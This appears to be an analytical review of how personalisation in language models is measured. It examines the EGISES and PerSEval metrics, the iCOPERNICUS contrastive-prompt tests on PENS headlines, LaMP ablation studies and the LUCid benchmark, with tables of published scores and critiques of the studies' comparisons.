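| ProphetNet | Expected headline | 0.548 | 0.289 | 0.135 |
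| T5 (base) | Expected headline | 0.592 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| NAML, type 1 | Reading history | 0.869 | 0.575 | 0.051 |
| NRMS, type 1 | Reading history | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.045 |
| EBNR, type 1 | Reading history | 0.935 | 0.793 | 0.029 |
| EBNR, type 2 | Reading history | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.013 |
| NRMS, type 2 | Reading history | 0.988 | 0.824 | 0.013 |

The general summarisers score much higher, but their input already contained the answer. Their scores roughly show how well copying can do and don't measure personalisation from a history. Copying a reader's words from the input is close to pure surface conditioning, and both EGISES and PerSEval reward it here. Interpreting a good score therefore requires knowing the prompt that produced it.

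The results for the five personalised models are more useful. An EGISES of 0.988 means that a model's headlines hardly reflect the differences between readers, and even the best of these models scores closer to that end of the scale than to the other with either distance measure.

The accuracy penalty also changes the models' ranking. With InfoLM distances, BRIO ranks first of the ten for responsiveness and BigBird-Pegasus fifth, but on PerSEval BigBird-Pegasus ranks first and BRIO third. Dasgupta and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two measures for InfoLM, but the scores they publish give about 0.82.

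### Agreement with human judgement

The abstract of the PerSEval paper reports correlations with human judgement of 0.73 (Pearson), 0.62 (Spearman) and 0.42 (Kendall). The conclusion gives 0.79, 0.68 and 0.47 instead. Pearson's coefficient compares the scores themselves, while the other two compare only how the scores rank the models.

The human judgements came from 169 graduate students. Each saw six pairs of headlines for one article and rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 6. One pair consisted of two readers' expected headlines, and the other five came from five of the ten models. The students weren't told where each pair came from. The researchers converted the ratings to distances and used them to calculate a human version of DEGRESS.

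These students hadn't written the expected headlines, and nobody asked them whether a headline suited a particular reader. KDM-LAB's notes on the code confirm that the survey contains no accuracy ratings and that other distance measures are used instead. The "human" score therefore combines human similarity ratings with an automatic accuracy score. It can show that DEGRESS matches people's judgments of how different two headlines are, but not that models with high scores served readers better.

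The agreement also depends on which automatic measure fills the gap. For the InfoLM version of PerSEval, the Pearson correlation ranges from 0.43 to 0.79 across the seven options. For the ROUGE-L version, it is only 0.23 when ROUGE-L also fills the gap. All of these figures compare ten models, too few for the Spearman and Kendall correlations reported in the abstract to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

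PerSEval does better on stability. Dasgupta and colleagues recalculated it on random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the data, with ten samples of each size, and the ranking of the ten models never changed. The ranking is therefore not due to the particular articles in the test. It could still be wrong, since a flawed formula can be just as stable.

### What the scores can't be used for

The most restrictive requirement is that several people have said what they wanted from the same item. PENS meets it, but LaMP doesn't. Most chat histories don't either, because two people rarely ask exactly the same question and both write down their ideal answer.

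Dasgupta and colleagues tried to address this with two OpenAI datasets in which people had rated summaries but not written their own. For each person, they joined all the summaries that person had rated above 6 out of 7 and used the result as the expected summary. To stand in for a model's personalised output, they repeated its summary several times, with more repetitions if the person had rated it lower. Some models got a PerSEval above 0.99 this way. The ROUGE-L version's correlation with the ratings was 0.90 on one dataset and −0.89 on the other. The researchers concluded that the method was inadequate for testing a measure of personalisation.

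Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) can misjudge how much two responses differ in meaning because it compares only how often each word occurs. "Soldiers capture hill" and "Troops take ridge" have no words in common, so JSD gives them the maximum distance, although they describe the same event. A model could give Alice one and Bob the other and appear responsive, even though it told them both the same thing. JSD also ignores word order, so it would treat "rebels attack army" and "army attack rebels" as identical.

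Random variation can have a similar effect, because two runs of the same prompt can give different headlines. If Alice's and Bob's expected headlines are 0.6 apart and chance alone puts the model's headlines 0.3 apart, the ratio is 0.5, even if the model never used their profiles. Running each prompt several times would show how much of the score is due to chance, but the EGISES formula doesn't correct for it.

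The scores are also only relative. BigBird-Pegasus has an EGISES of 0.097 with one form of ROUGE and 0.390 with BERTScore, which compares texts by the meanings of their words in context. Neither number measures how well the model personalises in absolute terms. Patel and colleagues warn that EGISES was not designed to test ICPL on its own and that ranking models by it can be misleading. They use it to compare the same model under different prompts, always with JSD as the distance. This is safer because many of the distortions affect both sides of the comparison, though not necessarily equally.

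### PerSEval in later studies

Later work has mostly used PerSEval to evaluate training methods. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) uses it to test whether artificially varied reading histories improve personalised summarisers. In *Action-On-Item Preference Flow*, Chatterjee, Kanjaria and colleagues (2026) use it to evaluate headlines from a small model conditioned on an encoded reading history. Sourish Dasgupta and Tanmoy Chakraborty co-wrote both studies and the papers that introduced EGISES and PerSEval, so neither study tests the measure independently.

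The 2026 study reports several other scores alongside PerSEval, comparing the trained system with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much larger language model prompted with two examples.

| Measure (higher is better) | Trained system | Prompted 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| PerSEval, JSD | 0.366 | 0.263 |
| PerSEval, ROUGE-SU4 | 0.341 | 0.125 |
| PerSEval, METEOR | 0.355 | 0.174 |
| Human rating of similarity, out of 6 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
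| BERTScore, out of 100 | 90.84 | 90.87 |

The trained system's PerSEval is at least twice the prompted model's when computed with METEOR or ROUGE-SU4, which both match words. But people rated the two systems' headlines almost the same for similarity, and the prompted model scores very slightly higher on BERTScore. The human ratings and BERTScore don't compare readers with each other, so they might miss a real gain in responsiveness. The gain could also come largely from wording, or from PerSEval's steep penalties turning small differences in accuracy into large differences in score. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude only that the headlines agree better with the references. To find out whether readers benefit, someone would have to show Alice and Bob both systems' headlines and ask which they prefer.

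## Do models personalise better when shown how two users differ?

A model given only Alice's reading history has to guess which parts distinguish her from other readers. She may have read a lot about the prime minister only because everybody did that month. If the prompt also includes Bob's history, the model can compare the two, and the headline it writes for Alice should fit her better.

Patel and colleagues tested this in 2024 with iCOPERNICUS, which they present as the first set of tests for in-context personalisation learning (ICPL). They gave 17 language models prompts with varying amounts of information about one or two readers, then compared the models' EGISES scores. They concluded that 15 of the models lacked true ICPL. Their published scores support a more mixed conclusion, since adding a second reader improved the score in 24 of 51 comparisons, and every change larger than 0.05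 came from the same five models.

### Six kinds of prompt

The articles, reading histories and expected headlines all came from PENS. Each prompt had room for 3,700 tokens, divided as follows.

| Prompt | Name in the study | Reading history | Examples | Article to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0-shot | 1,200 | none | 2,500 |
| Examples | 2-shot without history | none | 2 × 950 | 1,800 |
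| Both | 2-shot with history | 1,200 | 2 × 600 | 1,300 |
| Two readers, history | C-0-shot | 2 × 1,000 | none | 1,700 |
| Two readers, examples | C-2-shot without history | none | 2 × 950 | 1,800 |
| Two readers, both | C-2-shot with history | 2 × 850 | 2 × 450 | 1,100 |

An example is an earlier article and the headline the reader wrote for it. The contrastive prompts show two readers, and each example includes both readers' headlines for the same article.

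The models date from 2023 and have 7 or 13 billion weights, so they are far weaker than the models behind assistants in 2026. Three are base models, trained only to continue text. The other 14 were trained further to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. Patel and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models. They describe the experiment as a case study of their method and don't claim that the findings generalise.

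### Why more information shouldn't hurt

A model that can use a profile should also be able to ignore the parts it doesn't need, so adding information to the prompt shouldn't make its output worse. Patel and colleagues built three probes on this principle, which test whether adding example headlines, reading history or a second reader's profile helps. They call each failure a "paradox of less is more". A tie also counts as a failure, so a model passes only if the added information improves its output.

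The principle applies only if the richer prompt keeps everything that was in the poorer one. The comparison between history and examples doesn't meet this condition, because it replaces the history with two examples. A model may do worse with the examples because two written headlines give it less information than dozens of clicked ones.

The table gives the scores of nine of the models. Lower is better.

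| Model | History | Two readers, history | Examples | Two readers, examples | Both | Two readers, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 0.440 | 0.359 | 0.436 | 0.351 | 0.433 | 0.347 |
| Orca 2 13B | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.442 | 0.366 | 0.447 | 0.356 |
| Zephyr 7B β | 0.384 | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.391 | 0.349 | 0.362 | 0.338 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.360 | 0.341 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
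| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.369 |
| Tulu V2 DPO 7B | 0.325 | 0.338 | 0.345 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Stable Beluga 13B | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.412 |
| Llama 2 13B (base) | 0.412 | 0.418 | 0.371 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.474 |

Orca 2 7B's score improves with every addition to the prompt, and most when a second reader is added. Tulu V2 DPO 7B has the best single score, 0.325, with the plain history prompt, but does worse on all five others. By Patel and colleagues' count, Tulu V2 DPO 7B and three other models show every paradox, and only Orca 2 7B and Zephyr 7B β show none.

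Patel and colleagues take this as proof that ranking models by EGISES alone is misleading, since the five best scorers all show paradoxes and the two that pass rank lower. But the disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. An assistant writing for one user will normally see only that user's profile, and on the plain history prompt Tulu V2 DPO 7B scores 0.115 better than Orca 2 7B. Even Tulu's worst score is within 0.01 of Orca's best. The two Orca models had more room to improve because they score worse than all the others when the prompt includes only one reader.

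### Two of the counts use the wrong comparison

The study defines each paradox by a pair of prompts. Counts recomputed for these pairs from the published scores match the reported counts for only three of the five paradoxes.

| Paradox | Comparison as defined | Models that fail it | Comparison that matches the reported count | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History → examples | 7 | Same | 7 |
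| 2 | Examples → both | 11 | History → both | 7 |
| 3 | One reader's history → two readers' | 8 | Same | 8 |
| 4 | One reader's examples → two readers' | 11 | Same | 11 |
| 5 | Both, for one reader → both, for two | 8 | Two readers' history → two readers' both | 14 |

The last row matters most for the question of contrast. Patel and colleagues call paradox 5 the most serious, and report that only 3 of the 17 models used a second reader in the richest prompt. But the other 14 failed on a comparison between two prompts that both include the second reader, one with examples and one without, which tests whether examples help. The study defines the comparison as the richest one-reader prompt against the richest two-reader prompt, and 9 of the 17 models do better with the second reader.

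Patel and colleagues conclude from Paradox 2 that "reading history distracts", but the count they report compares two prompts that both include the history. When prompts with and without history are compared, ten models get worse with it, one ties and six improve, so the evidence that history distracts is stronger than they reported. The conclusion doesn't hold for contrastive prompts, though, where adding history to the examples improved 13 of the 17 scores.

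Under the comparisons as defined, Zephyr 7B β also fails, because its score worsens from 0.359 to 0.369 when history is added to the examples. Orca 2 7B is therefore the only model that passes them all. Tulu V2 DPO 7B no longer shows every paradox, since its richest prompt works slightly better with two readers than with one.

### Did the profiles push out the article?

The total length was fixed, so each addition left less room for the rest. The article's limit fell from 2,500 tokens in the plain history prompt to 1,100 in the richest contrastive prompt, and any text over the limit was cut. If the part Alice cared about was cut, more information about her could not make up for the loss.

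Patel and colleagues reply that shorter articles ought to be easier to summarise, yet several models did worse with shorter ones. They add that several models also passed tests with longer articles or histories, and conclude that article length doesn't explain the paradoxes. Their first point is weak, because an article that is missing its ending isn't the same as a short article.

Their figures on article length are a better defence. The median article had 493 tokens and 90% had no more than 1,180, so a limit of 1,100 would have shortened only a little over a tenth of them. The average drop among the 14 reported failures is 0.016. To lower the overall average by that much, the shortened articles would have to score about 0.15 worse. That is possible but unlikely, since news reports usually put the main points first.

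The examples were probably affected more. In the richest contrastive prompt, each had only 450 tokens, less than the median article, so more than half of the example articles would have been cut short if their lengths were typical. Their headlines may then have referred to things the model couldn't see.

The comparison between one reader's examples and two readers' examples avoids this problem, because both prompts divide their space in the same way. Contrast did worst in this comparison, with six models improving and 11 getting worse, so displacement can't explain all of the failures.

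### Small changes and a few large ones

The percentages Patel and colleagues report are hundredths of the EGISES scale, not relative changes. An average gain of "2.6%" from examples means an improvement of 0.026. The abstract's range of 1.6% to 3.6% for the 15 models that got worse is based on averages over groups of models. Individual drops on the contrastive tests range from 0.001 to 0.129.

Of the study's 85 verdicts (17 models on five paradoxes), 32 depend on a score change of 0.010 or less. Zephyr 7B α, for example, fails one test because its score moved from 0.351 to 0.352. Scores can also vary by chance between runs, since the models ran at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.6. Patel and colleagues report statistical significance for the six models that gained from a second reader's examples. With thousands of prompts, however, even a very small difference can be significant,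 and it could still depend on the template's wording.

The plain and contrastive scores also come from samples of different sizes, with 6,856 plain history prompts and 5,246 contrastive ones, so part of a small difference in scores could be due to which readers and articles each sample included.

Passing or failing all five reported comparisons is limited evidence about a model, because either can happen by chance. If a model's six scores fell in a random order, it would pass all five one time in 24. Among 17 models, chance alone would produce about 0.7 passes, and there were two. The chance of failing all five is the same, yet four models did. Those four are all built on Llama 2, so they aren't independent cases, but their results are some evidence that richer prompts make certain models worse. The two passes are much weaker evidence of a special ability.

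The effect of a second reader is easier to see when the models are grouped.

| Average change in EGISES (negative is better) | History | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models (3) | +0.024 | +0.092 | +0.108 |
| Orca 2 models (2) | −0.090 | −0.081 | −0.089 |
| All others (12) | −0.009 | +0.003 | −0.004 |

Adding a second reader to the prompt made almost no difference on average for most of the models with further training. The base models did much worse with two readers, perhaps because they had never learned to follow instructions and a prompt about two people needs more instruction. Orca 2 did benefit. Its developers trained it to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of stronger models, which might help it compare two profiles, but Stable Beluga had similar training data and didn't benefit in the same way.

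### A random reader and a survey

Patel and colleagues checked their results by giving three models a false second reader. They replaced the second reader's history with a random person's, or the second reader's example headlines with one that a random person had written for a random article. The scores got worse, which suggests that the contrastive tests were better than tests based on random choices.

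| Model | Worsening with a false history | With both false | With false examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.97% | 1.54% | 0.28% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1.96% | 1.78% | 0.46% |
| Tulu V2 DPO 7B | 1.94% | 2.20% | 0.56% |

If one percentage point here also equals 0.01 on the EGISES scale, the false history cancelled the entire 0.019 that Llama 2 13B Chat gained from seeing a second reader's history, and about 60% of Mistral's gain. The models' output therefore depended on what the second history contained, not just on the presence of a second person.

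However, when the replacement is random, the change could reflect a different topic rather than a different person. The check also doesn't explain why a correct second profile so often failed to help.

False examples reduced performance very little. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models recognised the random headline as irrelevant. Another explanation is that the models hardly used the second reader's examples, which would fit with how few models gained from them.

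Patel and colleagues also surveyed 339 people, mostly students, about headlines for 113 articles. Each person rated the similarity of ten pairs of headlines from 1 to 6. One pair came from two PENS readers, and the other nine came from the three models, with each model given each of the three contrastive prompts. They then recalculated EGISES from these ratings, but kept the automatic measure for the distance between a headline and its article.

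The new scores confirmed paradox 5 for Llama 2 13B Chat and Tulu V2 DPO 7B but reversed it for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, where a drop of 0.010 became a gain of 0.014. The survey compared only contrastive prompts with and without examples. It included no headlines from one-reader prompts, so it can't show whether adding a second reader helps or hurts. As in the later PerSEval survey, nobody asked whether a headline suited the reader it was for.

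### Distraction or an inability to tell readers apart?

Patel and colleagues often attribute the failures to distraction, citing Shi and colleagues, who showed that irrelevant text in a prompt can lead language models to make mistakes. In one example, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 writes an inconsistent headline for an unrelated article after carrying over the ideas of "adobe", "share" and "grow", which appeared in both readers' example headlines.

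This is a clear case of surface conditioning, but it doesn't show that the model can't personalise. A model might pick out what Alice wants from a short prompt but lose track of it in a crowded one. The tests count both this and an inability to personalise as a lack of ICPL. To separate them, an experimenter could replace Bob's profile with neutral text of the same length. If the score fell just as much, the added length would be the cause. The random-reader check was similar, but it used another person's profile, which may be more distracting than neutral text.

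EGISES alone can't establish whether models personalise better when shown how two users differ, because a model that wrote something irrelevant for each reader could get the same score as one that didn't adapt to them at all.

Later work gives some support to the distraction explanation. In *PerDucer*, Chatterjee, Batha and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to turn a reader's history into a few key phrases for the article at hand. Language models with unchanged weights scored 0.18 higher with these phrases than with the best prompts containing the history itself, on average across versions of PerSEval. The models could evidently adapt a summary once they had a short, relevant cue. However, the trained component had already predicted what the reader would want from the article, which is the hardest part of personalising. The models might therefore have shown the same improvement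 if they were poor at inferring preferences but good at following directions.

### Is a second reader a fair test?

There is a good case for contrastive prompts, which show a model two users' histories, because a single history doesn't show what other people read. If a model personalises much better for Alice once Bob's history is added to the prompt, it was probably missing something about Alice when it had only hers.

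Failure is weaker evidence that a model doesn't personalise. A contrastive prompt requires the model to keep two people's information apart, which ordinary use doesn't. A model might serve Alice well when given only her history, but attribute Bob's interests to her when given both. It may also gain little from seeing Bob's history because it has already learned roughly what most readers like from its training. And comparing Alice with only one other reader is a poor way to find what is unusual about her, since Bob may be the unusual one.

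A better EGISES score on PENS can also be misleading, because showing a model two labelled users encourages it to write different headlines for them, whether or not it has identified how they differ. People in PENS usually do want different headlines, so this could improve the score.

*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), written outside the group that developed these scores, raises the related objection that EGISES and PerSEval can rank outputs but can't show whether a single summary is helpful to a particular user. It proposes scoring each summary for one target reader on seven qualities, including relevance, fit with the reader's goals and fit with what the reader already knows. Applied to iCOPERNICUS, this would mean showing the model both profiles, grading only Alice's headline, and checking whether seeing Bob's profile had made it better for her.

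### What about newer models?

No published work appears to repeat the iCOPERNICUS tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest results come from the same research group, which has continued to test prompted models on PENS, but for other purposes.

In *Action-On-Item Preference Flow*, Chatterjee and colleagues gave several models prompts with two examples and scored the resulting headlines with PerSEval, where higher is better. On the version of PerSEval that uses word-frequency distances, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.222, about the same as a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model at 0.227, while DeepSeek-R1-32B did somewhat better and Qwen2.5-32B scored only 0.162. Newer models had no clear advantage on this measure, although Gemini beat LLaMA on the two versions that match words or short phrases. The form of the prompt can matter a lot, since DeepSeek-14B fell from 0.248 to 0.078 when the researchers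 used a chain of prompts instead. The scores don't show whether any of the models would improve with a richer prompt.

*Beyond Markovian Drifts* (Chatterjee, Batha and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts with both examples and history worked best for all four language models tested, including DeepSeek-R1-14B. In the 2024 study, however, adding history to examples made most models worse. Both results could be right, because the later study used PerSEval, a measure that includes accuracy. The later study also cites the 2024 one as evidence that long histories harm personalisation, but the 2024 prompts never held more than 1,200 tokens of any one reader's history, so they are weak evidence about long histories.

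Whether richer prompts count as a success could depend on the choice of score. In *Not All Is Lost*, Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues (2026) fed information about readers into DeepSeek-32B through a trained component. The overlap between its headlines and the expected ones, measured by ROUGE-L, rose by 53%, while two versions of PerSEval rose by only 5% and 9%. Patel and colleagues reported no accuracy scores for their 17 models. Some of the prompts they counted as failures may therefore have produced headlines closer to what each reader wanted, even though those headlines reflected the differences between readers slightly less well.

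## Which parts of a user's history does the model use?

In most LaMP tasks, each item in a user's history pairs an input, such as a film description, with the user's response, such as a tag. Each item also belongs to a particular person, resembles the new task to some degree, and has a position in the prompt. Researchers use *ablation* to find out which of these features a model relies on. They remove or scramble one feature, leave the rest alone, and measure how much performance changes.

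Ablation can miss a component that the model uses. The headline "Troops take ridge outside town" shows what its article was about, so deleting the article might barely lower the score even if the model normally uses it. Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which can improve the score by making room for more items.

### The same person or the same topic?

In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran a series of ablations on LaMP. Their main model was Flan-T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model that they had first trained on the LaMP tasks. It is tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest. In the first experiment, they compared four ways of choosing one past item to add to the prompt.

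| | Random item | Item most similar to the new task |
|---|---|---|
| From all users | Neither person nor topic matches | Topic matches |
| From this user | Person matches | Both match |

Similar text from the general pool improved results on film tagging and scholarly titles but worsened them on the other four tasks. The user's own items did better on most tasks, and the user's most similar item did best on almost all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that information about the person matters more than similarity to the task, and that similarity helps only when combined with that information.

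The experiment doesn't separate the two cleanly. Wu and colleagues searched a random sample of other people's items, the same size as an average user's history. But a researcher who has written 90 papers on graph algorithms will have several that are close to the next one, while 90 papers by random authors may include none. The text retrieved from other people was therefore probably less similar than the text retrieved from the user's own history. Even a random item from that history is likely to be closer in topic to the user's next item than a random item from anyone.

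Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat without training it on LaMP. The user's own items still helped on most tasks, but less than before, and they made tweet paraphrasing worse. Items from the general pool helped only with citations and scholarly titles.

### Mixing inputs and responses

The second experiment separated the inputs of past items from their responses. Wu and colleagues drew up three lists of past items: random ones from anyone, random ones from the user, and the user's most similar ones. They then took the inputs from one list and the responses from another. A prompt might pair one paper's abstract with the title of a different paper, possibly by another author. Each response belonged to its input only when both came from the same list.

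Better responses generally improved the score, while better inputs made little difference. In the headline task, for example, replacing random articles by the user with the most similar ones changed ROUGE-L from 0.155 to 0.153. Pairing each input with its correct response was also mostly unnecessary. In the scholarly-title task, random abstracts by the author with their correct titles scored 0.421, and replacing only the abstracts, which broke the pairing, raised the score to 0.428.

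Replacing only the titles gave 0.428 with one list and 0.445 with the other, and titles from random authors did slightly better than the author's own. This counts against the conclusion that a user's past responses matter most. On this task, an author's titles seem to have helped only when they were also close in topic to the new paper.

Product ratings were the exception to the finding about pairing. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model needs the review to interpret the rating, because a number from 1 to 5 has no meaning on its own. Customers may also differ in how they match scores to words, and this is often what makes a rating personal. One customer gives five stars to a kettle that "does the job" and another gives it three. A list of past scores shows how generous someone is on average, but not how their words translate into stars.

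Wu and colleagues also tried removing either the input or the response from each item. Inputs alone gave worse results than complete items on all four tasks. Responses alone did about as well as complete items for headlines and better for film tags and scholarly titles, but worse for ratings.

Responses are also short, so more of them fit into the prompt. When the prompt included a larger share of the history, the F1 score for film tagging (which balances missed tags against wrong ones) rose from 0.571 with complete items to 0.626 with tags alone. The headline score rose from 0.182 to 0.188. Some of this gain comes from the space saved. A tenth of an average film-tagging history is 16 films. Their descriptions would probably exceed the model's 512-token limit, while 16 tags take up very little of it.

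### Wrong labels in ordinary examples

The finding about pairing resembles an earlier result on in-context learning more broadly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed 16 worked examples of tasks such as sentiment classification to 12 models, including GPT-3. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative", performance dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

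Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model the kind of text it will be given, the possible answers and the format to use. The model has already learned to recognise positive reviews during training.

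Random labels hurt MetaICL least, lowering its score by less than one point. MetaICL was trained specifically to learn from examples in its prompt. Flan-T5-base may have ignored pairings for a similar reason, since training on LaMP had already taught it how titles usually relate to abstracts.

This explanation is less reassuring for personalisation than for sentiment classification. A model can learn from general text that "wonderful" is positive, but not that a particular customer gives three stars to kettles they like. If it ignores the pairings in that customer's history, it can't learn this habit from anywhere else.

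Later studies found that labels matter more than Min and colleagues' averages suggest:

- *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect varies widely between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, the gap between all-correct and all-incorrect labels was as large as 80 percentage points for one model. The tasks where labels hardly mattered were often ones the model couldn't do anyway.
- *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples for their similarity to the new item, as profile retrieval does. Random labels then caused significant drops on almost all the datasets tested.
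- Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability a model gives to the correct label as well as its accuracy. Random labels lowered these probabilities even where accuracy barely changed, and the harm grew with more examples. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on every task.

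Kossen and colleagues also ran a test close to personalisation. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. No model could have learned these labels in training, yet nearly all did better than chance after seeing examples, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. Models can therefore learn something about individual people from correctly labelled examples, at least when the task is to tell two writers apart.

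A model has more trouble learning a person's habits when those habits contradict the usual meaning of a label. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" and found that large models could follow the swap, while small ones relied more on the words' usual meanings. Kossen and colleagues found that even large models remained less certain about swapped labels, and that the gap levelled off without closing. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the swapped labels 52% to 53% of the time on two-label sentiment tasks, roughly the rate expected by chance.

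*Less Is Personal* tested whether personalisation in Qwen3.5-9B depends on the pairing of inputs and responses in a user's records. Adding the records to the prompt raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.041 per token. Shuffling the responses so that they no longer matched their inputs cut this gain to 0.018. An overall index of task performance fell only from 100 to 98.7, so measuring performance alone could easily have led to the conclusion that pairing hardly matters. However, the method had selected these records partly for how specific they were to the user, so pairing may matter more here than in an ordinary profile.

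### Taste, or vocabulary?

Past responses matter, perhaps because the model infers the user's taste or style from them, or perhaps because it copies their words and repeats the most common labels.

In film tagging, a history that contains only the user's past tags shows how often the user chose each tag, but not which kinds of film led to each choice. These frequencies are still information about the user. If a film could reasonably be tagged "sci-fi" or "dystopia", a user who has chosen "dystopia" forty times will probably choose it again. But a model that relies on frequency will fail whenever the user departs from habit for a reason that the film descriptions would have revealed.

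A high ROUGE score on titles and headlines may come from copying, because an author's earlier titles on a topic are likely to share technical terms with the next one. Matching the author's style, such as a preference for short titles or questions, could also raise the score. If style were the main cause, the same author's titles on other topics should also help. In Wu and colleagues' scholarly-title test, those titles did no better than strangers' titles, which suggests that vocabulary is the main cause, although the differences were small. A more direct test would remove the technical terms from the earlier titles but keep their style.

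*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, tests whether models can choose the right item for a user from a list. When the list included random alternatives, matching the request to an item by meaning was often sufficient to find the right one. When the alternatives were items the user had viewed, the models' advantage over a trained recommender largely disappeared. Adding six earlier records from the same category raised GPT-5.2's rate of picking the right item only from 23.8% to 24.7%.

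### Order and amount

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an item's position matters. They took the most similar tenth of each history and put the best matches first, last or in the middle.

| Task (measure) | Best first | Best in the middle | Best last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| Film tagging (accuracy) | 0.606 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Product rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.291 | 0.298 | 0.296 |
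| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.428 |
| Tweet paraphrase (ROUGE-1) | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

They conclude that items near the start of the prompt count more. The differences are small, and the limit on prompt length may explain some of them. If the software cut long prompts at the end, putting the best matches last would have removed them. But putting them first still helped when the prompt contained only responses, even when those were single-digit ratings, so the length limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

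Kossen and colleagues found the opposite when they gave models a run of examples with normal labels followed by an equal run with swapped labels, or the reverse. The models favoured whichever pattern came later. The disagreement might arise because Flan-T5 reads the whole prompt before it starts to answer, while Kossen and colleagues' Llama and Falcon models process it from left to right. A position effect found in one model may not hold in another.

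More history doesn't always help. In *Less Is Personal*, average performance was best with five retrieved records and worse with ten. The share of answers that were worse than those given without a profile rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

### When the important fact is off topic

All these experiments treat similarity to the task as a sensible way to choose from a user's history. This usually works in LaMP, because a journalist's past headlines are relevant to the next one. But even in LaMP, filtering by topic can discard useful items. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) trained a component to process a user's whole history. Performance on film tagging and scholarly titles fell when a filter first kept only the records that shared the most words with the task.

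Conversations with an assistant are more varied. Someone who asks for a workout routine may have revealed in a chat about homework that they are 15. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with a benchmark of 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on the user's age group, location, religion, health, professional field or preferred style of communication. The user never states this fact directly, either in the request or in earlier conversations, so the model has to infer it from hints such as "in my grade".

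For each request in the LUCid benchmark, Okite and colleagues chose the relevant conversations that were least similar to it and placed them among the irrelevant conversations that were most similar. They then measured Proximity Advantage, the percentage of requests for which the relevant conversation is closer in meaning to the request than a random irrelevant one is. Three earlier benchmarks scored between 91% and 99%, so a system could do well on them by searching for similar text. LUCid scored 51%, and its hard subset on age, location and religion scored 22%.

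On the hard subset, a standard similarity search over about 200 conversations had the relevant one among its top five results only 0.7% of the time. Picking five at random would find it about 2.5% of the time. The search does worse than chance because Okite and colleagues deliberately filled the history with misleading matches. The result shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common in real chat histories.

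Language models that ranked the conversations themselves did similarly poorly. Given 30 conversations that included the relevant one, GPT-5.4-mini put it in the top ten 8% of the time on the hard subset, compared with 33% for random ranking. Instructions to look for facts about the user, even off-topic ones, raised this to 12%. The same instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 13% to 35%, about the level of chance.

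Okite and colleagues then removed the search step and put the user's messages from 50 conversations directly into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that suited the user.

| Model | No history | All 50 conversations | Only the relevant ones | Fact stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7 | 57.2 | 80.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.4 | 51.4 | 70.5 | 94.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
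| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.1 | 49.0 | 74.4 | 95.4 |

The models could nearly always use the fact when the prompt stated it. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right conversation, and some was in drawing the inference from it. Qwen's score fell from 74.4% to 60.3% even in a version with just five conversations totalling about 1,000 tokens, so length wasn't the main obstacle. These are their companies' smaller models, and stronger ones might do better.

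The scores without any history look high because a generic answer often happens to suit the user. Averaged over the four models, cautious health advice was right for 74% of users with a medical condition, but only 10% of answers suited the user's location because the models tended to assume a Western country. Seeing the relevant conversation raised the location score to 83%, but it raised the age score only from 66% to 75%.

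In the age questions about safety, the models handled requests about alcohol or explicit content appropriately 91% to 100% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was a teenager, but only 26% to 51% of the time when they had to infer this from the relevant conversation. Results for film recommendations were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave suitable ones 29% of the time when told the user's age group and 60% when it had to infer it. The film scores are weak evidence of whether a model had worked out the user's age, because there were few film questions and the model judge failed almost any list that included an R-rated film.

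## What does swapping in another person's history prove?

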